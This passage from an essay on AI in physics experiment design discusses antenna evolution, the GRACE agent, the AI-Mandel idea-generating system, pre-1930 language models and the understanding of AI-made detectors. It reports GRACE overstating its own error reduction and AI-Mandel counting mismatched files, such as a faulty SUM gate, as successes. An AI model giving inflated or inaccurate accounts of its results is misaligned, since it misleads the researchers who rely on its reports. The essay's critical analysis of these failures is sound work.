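The simulator limits the search as well. The GENETIS team ruled out cones shorter than 37.5 centimetres because it could not trust the simulation for them, so the search would have missed a good short antenna. The first search also improved only ARA's antennas for vertically polarised waves. Machtay, Rolla and Patton (2023), in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Optimize Antenna Designs for Improved Sensitivity*, point out that Antarctic ice can change the polarisation of radio waves on their way to the detector, so the antennas for horizontally polarised waves may be more important than physicists had thought.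 The team plans to evolve both types together.

Other omissions concern building and cost. *ECLIPSE* (Foreback, Weiler and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, takes a step towards including them with software for designing space hardware. The software counts the impedance loss and evolves antennas for two goals, sensitivity in chosen directions and a small number of parts. It tested almost 80,000 designs in two weeks on a supercomputer. The team picked two designs from the Pareto front, one with the fewest parts and a more complex one that was better at rejecting signals from unwanted directions. An engineer can choose between them without assigning weights to the two goals. But the number of parts is only a rough measure of how easy an antenna is to launch, since a block 40 centimetres long counts the same as a small rod.

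The same choices arise when AI agents design experiments. Hill and Ryoo asked GRACE, their agent for particle physics, to design a detector that identifies muons by using iron to stop other particles, such as pions. When GRACE increased the iron in each of four layers from 20 to 30 centimetres, its measure of pion rejection rose from 1.72 to 12.75, but the relative spread in the energy that muons left in the detector, which should be small, grew from 0.16 to 0.46. Which version is better depends on what the detector is for and on the price of the extra iron, but GRACE does not account for cost, construction time or engineering feasibility.

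Even a score that includes the right measurements can hide a weakness by averaging them. In another test, GRACE replaced a single block of crystal with separate towers for measuring the energy of electrons, and reported that the average error fell by 38.7 per cent. The errors it listed at three energies give an improvement of only about 28 per cent. At the highest energy, the error was larger for the towers than for the block, at 1.31 per cent compared with 0.95 per cent.

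Robustness is easy to overlook because a simulator puts every part exactly where the design says. Suppose one design scores 100 when perfectly built and 60 if a part is a millimetre out of place, while another scores 95 in both cases. A search that simulates only perfectly built designs picks the first, though most builders would want the second. Averaging the score over small random errors would fix this, but it would require many more simulations.

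Vischia recommends adding a cost term to the score but does not expect any formula to cover everything. He wants the program to return a range of solutions near the optimum, so that a physicist can pick the most practical one. The more slowly the score gets worse away from the optimum, the wider that range is and the less precisely the builders have to work.

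## AI-Mandel and systems that propose their own research questions

In all the projects described so far, people decided what to search for. Even the language model that writes general rules started from families of states that its makers had picked. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, November 2025) presents a system that also picks the question. The system, AI-Mandel, is named after Leonard Mandel, whose work on induced coherence underlies path identity. It reads abstracts of physics papers, proposes ideas for quantum optics, and passes them to PyTheus, which designs the experiments. According to its makers, people set it no task beyond finding interesting ideas in quantum physics.

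### From three abstracts to an experiment

AI-Mandel consists of several copies of o4-mini, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, each with its own instructions. One copy, the Researcher, writes the ideas. Its prompt contains the abstracts of three random quantum physics papers, a description of what PyTheus can and cannot do, some example files, and two concepts it must combine. The concepts come from Impact4Cast, a machine-learning system that has access to millions of papers and predicts which unexplored combinations will have a high impact. The Researcher can look up more abstracts, or write down three ideas and choose one.

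A second copy, the Novelty Supervisor, compares this idea with the system's earlier ones and with published PyTheus designs. It is also instructed to assess whether the idea could plausibly meet the standard of a selective journal such as *Physical Review Letters*. If it accepts the idea, a Judge checks whether the physics makes sense and whether PyTheus could handle the idea. Either can send the idea back with criticism, and the Researcher revises it until both accept it or the attempts run out. The agents sometimes keep repeating themselves despite the feedback, so in every third round a Mediator reads the conversation and points out the problem.

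Accepted ideas go into a pool. Another copy, the Expert, takes one at random and translates it into a PyTheus file that specifies the target, the number of extra photons and the forbidden connections. If PyTheus returns an error message, the Expert corrects the file and tries again.

The pool reached 187 ideas. The Expert ran 804 implementations, of which 739 succeeded, and 184 of the ideas worked at least once. Arlt and his co-authors then themselves reviewed the 184 designs and chose the seven they thought most suitable for a full research project. They have turned two of these into separate papers, and a third contributed to one of those papers.

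The physicists singled out fewer than 4 per cent of the ideas that passed the machine's filters, although they believe many others could become papers or student theses. They report no ratings from outside the team. In an earlier project, Gu and Krenn had asked roughly 100 research group leaders to evaluate AI-generated ideas.

### A swap that contained a teleportation

One of the two ideas that became papers is a way for Alice and Bob, who are in different places, to exchange the unknown states of two photons. The Expert's file lists what should happen in each case, with Alice's photon first:

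$$|00\rangle \to |00\rangle, \quad |01\rangle \to |10\rangle, \quad |10\rangle \to |01\rangle, \quad |11\rangle \to |11\rangle.$$

It also forbids any source that connects Alice's input directly with Bob's output, or Bob's input with Alice's output.

Physicists could already do this with teleportation. Alice and Bob first share an entangled pair. Alice makes a Bell-state measurement on her half of the pair together with the photon whose unknown state she wants to send, and tells Bob the result. Bob uses the result to adjust his half, which then has that state. Two teleportations in opposite directions exchange two states.

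PyTheus's layout uses path identity, so it is impossible to tell which sources produced the photons. It does not need a pair shared in advance. While analysing the layout, Arlt and colleagues discovered "by accident" that one of its main components is a new form of teleportation.

AI-Mandel's summary of the idea, printed in an appendix to the paper, does not mention teleportation. It describes Bell-pair sources and a central measurement on extra photons, as a textbook might. The language model had generated a reasonable question, PyTheus found an unusual answer, and people recognised what was new about it. Arlt and his co-authors acknowledge that AI-Mandel could not recognise this itself.

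The other idea that became a paper extends entanglement swapping from single photons to groups of four. Its target has eight terms, which look arbitrary until one groups them as

$$|0_L\rangle|0_L\rangle + |1_L\rangle|1_L\rangle, \qquad |0_L\rangle = |0000\rangle + |1111\rangle, \quad |1_L\rangle = |0011\rangle + |1100\rangle,$$

leaving out normalisation. Each group of four stores one value, which physicists call a logical qubit. Every term in a group has an even number of 1s, so a single flipped photon reveals itself. The experimenter cannot correct the error, because 1000 could have come from 0000 or from 1100.

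The target is correct, but the full design needs 16 photons from eight sources. At the source and laser rates used earlier for the twelve-photon GHZ state, any given set of eight sources would fire together about once in four years. The authors call the proposal immediately actionable, but that can hardly be true of the full design with such sources. Their follow-up paper begins with simpler versions.

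### Files that do not match the idea

In AI-Mandel's statistics, a success means that PyTheus found a design for the file it received. The file may still fail to express the idea, as in several examples in the paper's appendix.

The clearest is the SUM gate, one of the final seven. It acts on two photons with the values 0, 1 and 2. The first photon keeps its value, and the second receives the sum of the two, starting again from 0 after 2. The Expert's file is right for six of the nine possible inputs and wrong for the three in which the sum goes past 2:

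| Inputs | A SUM gate gives | The file asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

The inputs (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1) would all give the output (0,0), which is impossible for a reversible gate. A design that fits this file is therefore not a SUM gate, but it counted as a success, and the paper does not mention the error.

Another of the seven is a quantum perceptron. An ordinary perceptron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and responds if the total passes a threshold. AI-Mandel's summary describes a tunable version, but the file specifies a fixed AND operation, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

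The most ambitious idea concerns geometric phases. A quantum state carried round a closed loop can come back with an extra phase that depends on the shape of the loop. One can picture the state of a two-level particle as an arrow pointing to a place on a sphere, and the phase is half the solid angle that the arrow's path encloses. In the experiment Arlt and colleagues describe, the experimenter would teleport the state from A to B, from B to C, and back to A, rather than move it round a loop in space.

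An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose each link also turns the arrow by 90 degrees, first from "up" to the *x* direction, then from *x* to *y*, and finally from *y* back to "up". The path encloses one eighth of the sphere, a solid angle of π/2, so

$$|0\rangle \to e^{-i\pi/4}\,|0\rangle.$$

A phase that applies to the whole state has no measurable effect on its own. To detect it, the experimenter would have to compare the state with a reference that took no part in the loop. In an interferometer that would otherwise send every photon to one exit, the phase would reduce that share to about 85 per cent.

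The effect depends entirely on the links. If they only pass the state on, the state comes back unchanged. The paper leaves the question of which links would guarantee a phase to future research.

It is also unclear how much of this idea came from AI-Mandel. None of the seven summaries in the appendix mentions a loop. Six match the other six ideas, and the remaining one describes an open chain of entanglement swaps that would imitate a phase transition in a model from solid-state physics. Its file specifies only an entangled pair at the two ends of the chain. Either the authors added the loop when they interpreted the result, or it was in a longer description that the paper does not include.

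### The choices people had already made

The claim that AI-Mandel has no human-defined task is only partly right, because its makers chose quantum optics as the field and limited it to experiments that PyTheus, its only design tool, can represent. They also instructed the Researcher to propose networks, protocols and transformations, "especially swapping/teleportation", and not to propose experiments whose only goal is to produce a state. Five of the final seven ideas involve swapping or teleportation.

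The prompts serve the same purpose as the objective function in the earlier searches, but they set criteria for questions instead of designs, and in words instead of numbers. Here too, people had to steer the search away from unwanted results. Without Impact4Cast's concepts or the record of earlier ideas, the proposals often clustered around a few themes. The physicists also made the final decision about what was interesting, without writing down a standard for it.

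Arlt and his co-authors see this arrangement as temporary. They want to add more design tools and have the system generalise its own results by writing code, as in meta-design. They also point out that the system lacks the interest, curiosity and desire for surprise that lead people to their questions, and suggest that researchers may have to recreate these artificially. This suggestion goes further than Krenn's essay with Champion, in which people would still set the grand directions.

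### Ability and right

*QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026), a paper on an agent that searches for new phases of matter, calls idea generation arguably the most human part of research. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, made a stronger claim at an American Physical Society (APS) meeting in March 2026. According to Physics World, he said that "asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist" and is so far entirely a human domain. He argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists are at their best when they depart from it.

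AI-Mandel is a partial counterexample. Its makers push it away from the consensus by forcing it to combine concepts that nobody has combined yet, and they found two of the resulting ideas good enough to develop into papers. But the concepts come from a program that learned from past papers what tends to have an impact, so AI-Mandel may never propose an idea that breaks with those patterns.

The opposing view is that choosing questions is one more task to automate. Ginsberg was replying to Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard who uses hundreds of AI agents at once. Schwartz expects AI to do most of the creative steps and write papers from start to finish by the summer of 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), which draws on interviews by the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans. Schwartz thinks that a year after that, people will no longer understand what AI is doing.

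The best evidence in those interviews for rapid progress concerns answering questions. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test for which Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems that take leading physicists about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than $3 per correct answer, and found subtle mistakes in the physicists' own solutions. A model this good would probably have noticed the faulty SUM gate too. But physicists had chosen every problem and already had an answer to compare with. Raju told Kagan-Kans that one can also ask AI about open research, but that this would not be an evaluation.

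Choosing is harder to test because there is no answer to check against. 虎嗅网 quotes Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that nobody can give physicists a machine-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin adds that the field is short of experiments, not ideas. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026) reports a related point from Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not be the one that describes nature. If experiments are the bottleneck, a machine that produces 187 feasible ideas makes the choice harder, because a laboratory can build only a few of them.

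Some physicists want people to keep doing physics even if machines do it better. Kagan-Kans asked physicists whether they would accept an answer to quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics done by people. Schwartz would accept it. Juan Maldacena, one of the most influential living theorists, thinks it does not matter who creates the knowledge as long as people can understand it. Harlow would refuse, and said he would probably not look at the result. Better technology cannot settle this disagreement, because Harlow would still object if the machine chose its research questions well.

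Physicists have no agreed position on the matter. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, is leading work on an APS policy statement about AI. The statement is expected around spring 2027, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). Demers hopes that AI will leave more time to teach students what the interesting questions are. She sees the widest agreement on the principle that physicists are responsible for whatever they publish under their names.

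Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* reports that the society's journals let authors use AI, even for scientific reasoning, if they disclose it, and that the policy emphasises human accountability. These rules cover the writing and reviewing of papers. A physicist could comply with them and still let a machine choose the topic, as long as a person is accountable for the result.

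### Models that know nothing after 1900 or 1930

One way to test whether AI can make original discoveries is to hide discoveries people have already made. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version in which a committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough and give the system everything known before it and nothing later.

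Removing later knowledge from training data is difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They plan to test it on later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and describe such models as free of contamination by construction. Yet 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Historical collections contain wrongly dated documents, and digitisation can mix in later text.

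*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models generally show no knowledge of events after their cut-off dates, but according to the paper, this does not rule out leaks. A model that cannot name an event from 1950 may simply be bad at recalling events, including those in its training data.

The results so far are weak. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that classical physics could not explain, and the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once generated the explanation that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of the photon, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers failed.

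The choice of puzzles had also helped the model. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes extra training on how observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay conflict with nineteenth-century physics. Hla chose these observations already knowing that they led to new physics, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many unexplained observations deserved attention.

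*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at finding patterns in data (induction) and increasingly good at deriving consequences from premises (deduction), but structurally incapable of inventing new explanations (abduction). Einstein, for example, had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms because they were the premises from which deduction would start.

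The experiments do not establish a claim as strong as "structurally incapable". The historical models are small and were trained on little text. Hla's base model learned from 22 billion tokens (word fragments), so its failures may come from a lack of general ability. There is also some evidence against Zahavy's claim. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told *Nature* that the AI had introduced small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

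Mullainathan's own experiment had a less encouraging result. He and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to describe the systems, but it used a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

张 concludes from results like these that AI is better at finding patterns than at judging which problems are worth sticking with. The claim about judgment may be true, but these experiments did not test it, because people chose the problem in each one, as they would in the Einstein Test. AI-Mandel does choose its own problems, but its makers have not published a comparison that would show how well it chooses. They ran some of the rejected ideas through PyTheus to see whether those ideas would work, but did not report whether physicists found them less interesting than the accepted ones.

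A more direct test would be to give a historical model a list of problems that were open in 1900 and ask which deserved ten years of work. Researchers could compare its ranking with what happened later, at least for the problems that someone pursued.

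## Whether physicists need to understand a design that works

AI-Mandel takes over part of the first human task, choosing the question. People sometimes fail at the last task, working out why a design succeeds. Krenn and Champion write that Krenn's team studied the new gravitational-wave detectors for half a year and could calculate what the detectors do, with software or by hand, but could not say why they work. The detector paper does explain three of the designs, but most of the collection is still unexplained.

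These detector designs list every mirror and laser, and physicists know how each part behaves. This makes them unlike AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes with a large neural network, which is a black box. But physicists don't know which combinations of parts produce the gain. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs to know this before building and using such a detector.

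### Using a design without an explanation

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) give both examples in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. Although they defend human understanding as an indispensable aim of science, they accept that doctors can use a treatment once clinical trials show that it works, while researchers continue to study why.

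Physicists could treat a detector the same way. They can measure its noise, check its readings by moving a mirror a known distance, and compare its signals with those of a second detector. None of this requires a theory of why the detector is so quiet. Few physicists can derive all the results behind the instruments they already use.

Insisting on an explanation can also mean accepting a less capable design. The detector team gave up half the sensitivity of its neutron-star design to get a version simple enough to explain. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for machine-learning models, which can be less flexible when they are easier to interpret. The review recommends that physicists first ask what they would do with an explanation.

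Heidari and Mohseni object to the comparison with existing instruments because somebody understands those instruments. A physicist who can't explain a laser can ask a specialist, but there is no one to ask about a design that nobody understands. This difference is real, though it doesn't show that the design is unsafe to use.

### Explanation as the aim of physics

Krenn expects that physicists will probably soon face computer solutions they can no longer understand, a future he calls the "dystopia of future science". He considers this unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports this remark from a forthcoming book by the journalist Grace Huckins.

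*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, the 2022 paper by Krenn and eleven co-authors, illustrates the view with an imaginary case in which a computer finds the best material yet for storing energy. Batteries would improve enormously, but chemists would have gained no understanding unless they could use the underlying principle elsewhere without another computation. Path identity shows how useful such a principle can be in quantum optics. The (10,6,6) layout was one more entry in a list until Krenn worked out the trick behind it, which then led to a whole family of experiments.

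Not everyone has accepted understanding as an aim of physics. The philosopher Carl Hempel considered it a subjective by-product of science, of interest to psychologists. Even if it is an aim, physicists build a gravitational-wave detector to learn about black holes and neutron stars, and they could do so without understanding why the detector's noise is low. The case for understanding a design is stronger when the design is itself the discovery, as it often is in quantum optics.

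Heidari and Mohseni suggest a way to keep using unexplained results without forgetting that they are unexplained. They call a finding "verified" if accepted methods have confirmed it, and "understood" if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Researchers would state which kind they are reporting and disclose when an argument relies on a finding nobody understands. Funders would pay researchers to explain verified findings, beginning with those whose failure would be costly or on which many others depend. By that standard, explaining a detector that costs billions should come well before explaining a tabletop experiment.

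### Knowing when a design will fail

People who know why a design works can tell which changes would ruin it. That is a practical reason to look for an explanation, whatever physics is for.

The broadband detector provides an example. According to its designers, it cancels radiation-pressure noise by measuring the mixture *b*<sub>2</sub> + *Kb*<sub>1</sub> of the outgoing light, where *K* is large at low frequencies. Suppose that a fraction ε of the light gets lost on its way to the photodetector. Quantum mechanics replaces the lost light with new random fluctuations, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, which have nothing to do with those that pushed the mirrors. The detector then measures

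$$\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(a_2+s)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(v_2+Kv_1).$$

If all the fluctuations are equally strong, the noise power relative to the signal, compared with a detector without losses, is

$$N = 1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,(1+K^2).$$

A loss of 1 per cent raises the noise power by only 2 per cent where *K* = 1, but doubles it where *K* = 10 and multiplies it by ten where *K* = 30. A builder who has the explanation therefore knows that small losses between the interferometer and the photodetector will do the most harm at low frequencies, where this design gets most of its advantage.

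A simulator would give the same answer if someone thought to raise the losses there. But a large grid has hundreds of settings, and the explanation shows which ones to worry about. The explanation is even more valuable for effects that the simulator leaves out. A physicist who knows that the design depends on a precise cancellation can ask whether it would be spoiled by, for example, stray light scattered from the vacuum tube's walls.

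Heidari and Mohseni make the general point that success in familiar conditions does not guarantee success in new ones. They want at least one check that does not depend entirely on the AI system being examined.

### Three separate checks

When people say that an AI-generated design "works", they may mean that it performs as intended in simulation, that a laboratory has built it successfully, or that physicists can explain it. A design can pass any of these checks and fail another.

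Krenn and Champion note that physicists can verify a solution with tools independent of the algorithm that found it. This catches programming errors, but not a false assumption that both tools share. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes such a case in materials science. About a decade ago, a large comparison confirmed that independent programs for calculating material properties agreed to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Yet the standard methods in such programs underestimate band gaps, the energies that determine whether a material conducts electricity. Researchers know about this error and allow for it, but they might not know about a comparable error in a new kind of detector.

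Physical effects missing from the simulator can still affect a real device. Max Planck Research (2024) notes that someone still has to show in practice that unexpected effects do not cancel the detectors' theoretical advantages, and that people are cautious about radical changes to an experiment costing billions. But even after an experiment succeeds, physicists can disagree about the explanation. Critics of the four-crystal Bell experiment accept the data but reject the team's interpretation.

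A good explanation can't replace the other checks either. The inventors of path identity understood their principle, but their design for six photons in five dimensions was wrong because it produced unwanted terms, which a simulation would have revealed.

### What needs checking before a discovery

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, July 2026), a review, sets out when physicists must verify the AI they use and when they also need to understand it. Its advice mainly concerns machine learning in data analysis, but some of it also applies to experiment design. Heinrich also co-wrote the *Nature* review.

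The consequences of an error depend on where in an experiment the AI is used and which statistical question it answers. If an algorithm is inefficient at picking out interesting particle collisions, physicists will have to collect more data. Their conclusions are still valid if they know the algorithm's efficiency, but they may announce a false discovery if they have it wrong.

The neutrino antenna shows how this distinction applies to a design. An antenna with a smaller effective volume detects fewer neutrinos, but that doesn't by itself mislead physicists. The evolved antenna's score fell from 5.25 to 4.00 when its designers included the signal lost at the cable. Physicists who used the higher figure to interpret real data would underestimate the number of neutrinos reaching the Earth by about 24 per cent. They must verify how the antenna responds, but they can work out later why its shape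 is the best.

Grosso and colleagues accept opaque methods where physicists can test the output thoroughly, as with fast simulations that reproduce the statistics of slower ones. They consider interpretability essential when a system's decisions control an experiment, because people have to check that those decisions serve the scientific goal and do not exploit artefacts. They also require an explanation when an output is meant to lead to physical understanding. If a program flags an excess of strange events, physicists need to know what is strange about them before they can tell new physics from a faulty detector.

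For claims of discovery, the review recommends several complementary checks, stress tests under varied conditions, independent validation, and scrutiny by the wider community when the stakes are high. Physicists should be especially careful when they use a tool on data unlike the data it was trained or tested on. AI agents that write analyses should work only on simulated data until the final test, so that they cannot tailor the analyses to chance fluctuations in the real data.

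Verification also has limits, as Grosso and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists know the right answer in a simulation, but the simulation may not match nature, and real data come with no known answer. Physicists are therefore least able to test a method in the situations where they might discover something new.

### Microscope, muse and agent

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* distinguishes three ways in which AI can contribute to understanding. It draws on a literature review and on dozens of scientists' accounts of how computers had helped them to new ideas.

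AI can be a "computational microscope" that lets people see things experiments cannot yet show. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it. People then had to work out what this meant for other proteins.

It can also inspire scientists, as an "artificial muse". Chemists expected ammonia under high pressure to form a dense solid of NH<sub>3</sub> molecules, but a computer search found alternating layers of NH<sub>2</sub> and NH<sub>4</sub>. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acids and bases, and could then apply the idea to other substances without a simulation. The paper's example from quantum optics is path identity.

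In the remaining role, "agent of understanding", a machine would generalise from its own results without human help. The authors had found no example of this in 2022. They proposed that a machine would qualify if it met either of two conditions. The first, adapted from de Regt's criterion for scientists, is that it can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

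They turned the second condition into a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee finds their explanations equally good in a variety of contexts, the teacher has understood the theory.

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which De Regt himself co-wrote, criticizes this test. A good teacher would fail with a poor student, while a teacher and student who shared the same wrong explanation would pass. The result would also depend on the referee, because the test does not specify which contexts to use or what counts as a good explanation.

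They propose testing the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and testing the teacher separately. The questions should cover facts, reasons, and what would happen if something changed, such as "What would a 1 per cent loss do to the broadband detector?" They regard this last kind as the most demanding, because answering it takes a good explanation and the ability to use it.

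Barman and colleagues acknowledge that for new science there may be no expert who knows the right answers. In experiment design, however, a simulator can provide answers to thousands of questions about what happens when someone changes a mirror or a laser. These questions would test how well people understand the simulated design, and that understanding is missing for most of the detectors.

Krenn and Champion have since conceded that the 2022 test cannot be used on a large scale. They have called for a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine-made solutions with diagrams, new examples and exercises, and wrote that they had seen no practical effort toward one. A chess experiment comes close. According to Newsroom America, Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters learn ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving positions instead of reading explanations. The grandmasters got better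 at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it is hard to judge how completely.

Philosophers also disagree about whether machines understand anything themselves. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) treats understanding as a matter of skill and argues that no current or near-future algorithm has it, although AI can improve the skills of people who work with it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the thing it represents, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn is only weakly unified. Mullainathan's model, which used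 a different law of gravity for each of many planetary systems, fits that description.

### Plausible but false explanations

The 2022 paper sets aside whether the machine's explanation is true, because some philosophers argue that false theories can give genuine understanding. Newton's theory of gravity is false in some respects and still explains the tides. But a builder who relies on a false explanation of how a detector works may protect the wrong part of it.

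An unusual drawing can easily suggest a wrong explanation of why a design works. The broadband detector's most striking feature is the lasers at the far ends of its arms, but Krenn and colleagues ruled them out as the source of the gain by swapping in Voyager's arrangement. Sealing the leak behind the optical spring did reduce the sensitivity, as their explanation required.

Removing a part can mislead, however. One of MELVIN's rows of four beam splitters was useless, yet removing a single splitter spoiled the result, so a tester who tried only that would have concluded that the splitter was essential. It helps to remove parts in groups as well as singly, and to optimise the remaining settings again each time. If the design then works again, the removed parts were not essential.

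Another test is to predict a case that was not used to find the explanation. This could help decide between the two published accounts of the broadband detector, one based on cancelling radiation-pressure noise and the other on offsetting the delays in the arms. If every mirror in the simulator had infinite mass, light could not move the mirrors, so there would be no radiation-pressure noise to cancel. The long cavity should then lose its benefit on the first account but keep much of it on the second, because the delay of light in the arms does not depend on the mirrors' mass. Krenn and colleagues' finding that amplitude fluctuations barely reach the detector already favours the first account, but this test would compare the two directly.

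Physicists can also check an explanation by deriving the result by hand and comparing it with a simulation. According to the explanation of the prism-shaped six-photon GHZ design, the unwanted term uses three weak connecting edges, which gives a fidelity of 3/(3 + *w*<sup>4</sup>), or 0.926 at *w* = 0.7. Someone who thought the term used two weak edges would get 3/(3 + *w*<sup>2</sup>), or 0.860, and a simulation would reveal the mistake. The comparison needs a value of *w* well above zero, because both formulas give almost 1 when *w* is close to zero.

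A correct derivation may not give the reader an idea to use elsewhere, as Krenn found with MELVIN's first GHZ design. Deriving a result is therefore a good way to catch false explanations, but it doesn't help much in finding useful ones.

### Explanations from language models

Language models are now good enough at physics for a serious attempt. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, who re-examined 250 answers marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. Only 12 contained a real physics error. The others had been marked wrong because of faults such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent.

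AI models have improved quickly on harder problems. Kagan-Kans reports that in September leading models could solve about 60 per cent of Raju's unpublished research problems, and that GPT-6 Astra later did far better on the completed set. Failures by older models are therefore a poor guide to what current ones can do. AI-Mandel, for example, did not identify the new form of teleportation in its own design, but it ran on a small model from 2025.

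Solving a problem is still different from explaining a design, because the problems had definite answers, whereas many accounts of a detector can sound right. *Simulation-grounded agentic AI for discovering interpretable gravitational-wave surrogates* (2026) describes a system that addresses part of this difficulty. A language model writes readable formulas for the gravitational waves from spinning black holes on elongated orbits. The system compares each formula with simulations it did not use to construct the formula, and the model then revises its work. The paper includes this check because language models can produce plausible but physically incorrect hypotheses.

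A formula that matches the simulations describes the waves but may not explain their shape. The same procedure could also test explanations. A model could propose which part of a detector causes the gain, predict the effects of a series of changes, and check those predictions in the simulator. Grosso and colleagues note that physics analysis has no equivalent of the proof checkers mathematicians use to test whether an argument is valid. For a simulated design, predictions that the simulator could disprove would be a partial substitute.

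None of these studies tested whether a model could explain one of the unexplained detectors. The designs are public and their performance is computable, so the experiment would need fairly few resources. It should also include the before-and-after test for people. A model might predict every change correctly and still leave physicists unable to do so, in which case they would have reliable predictions but no better understanding of the detector. Krenn hopes that tools, possibly also based on AI, will break difficult solutions into pieces that people can manage.
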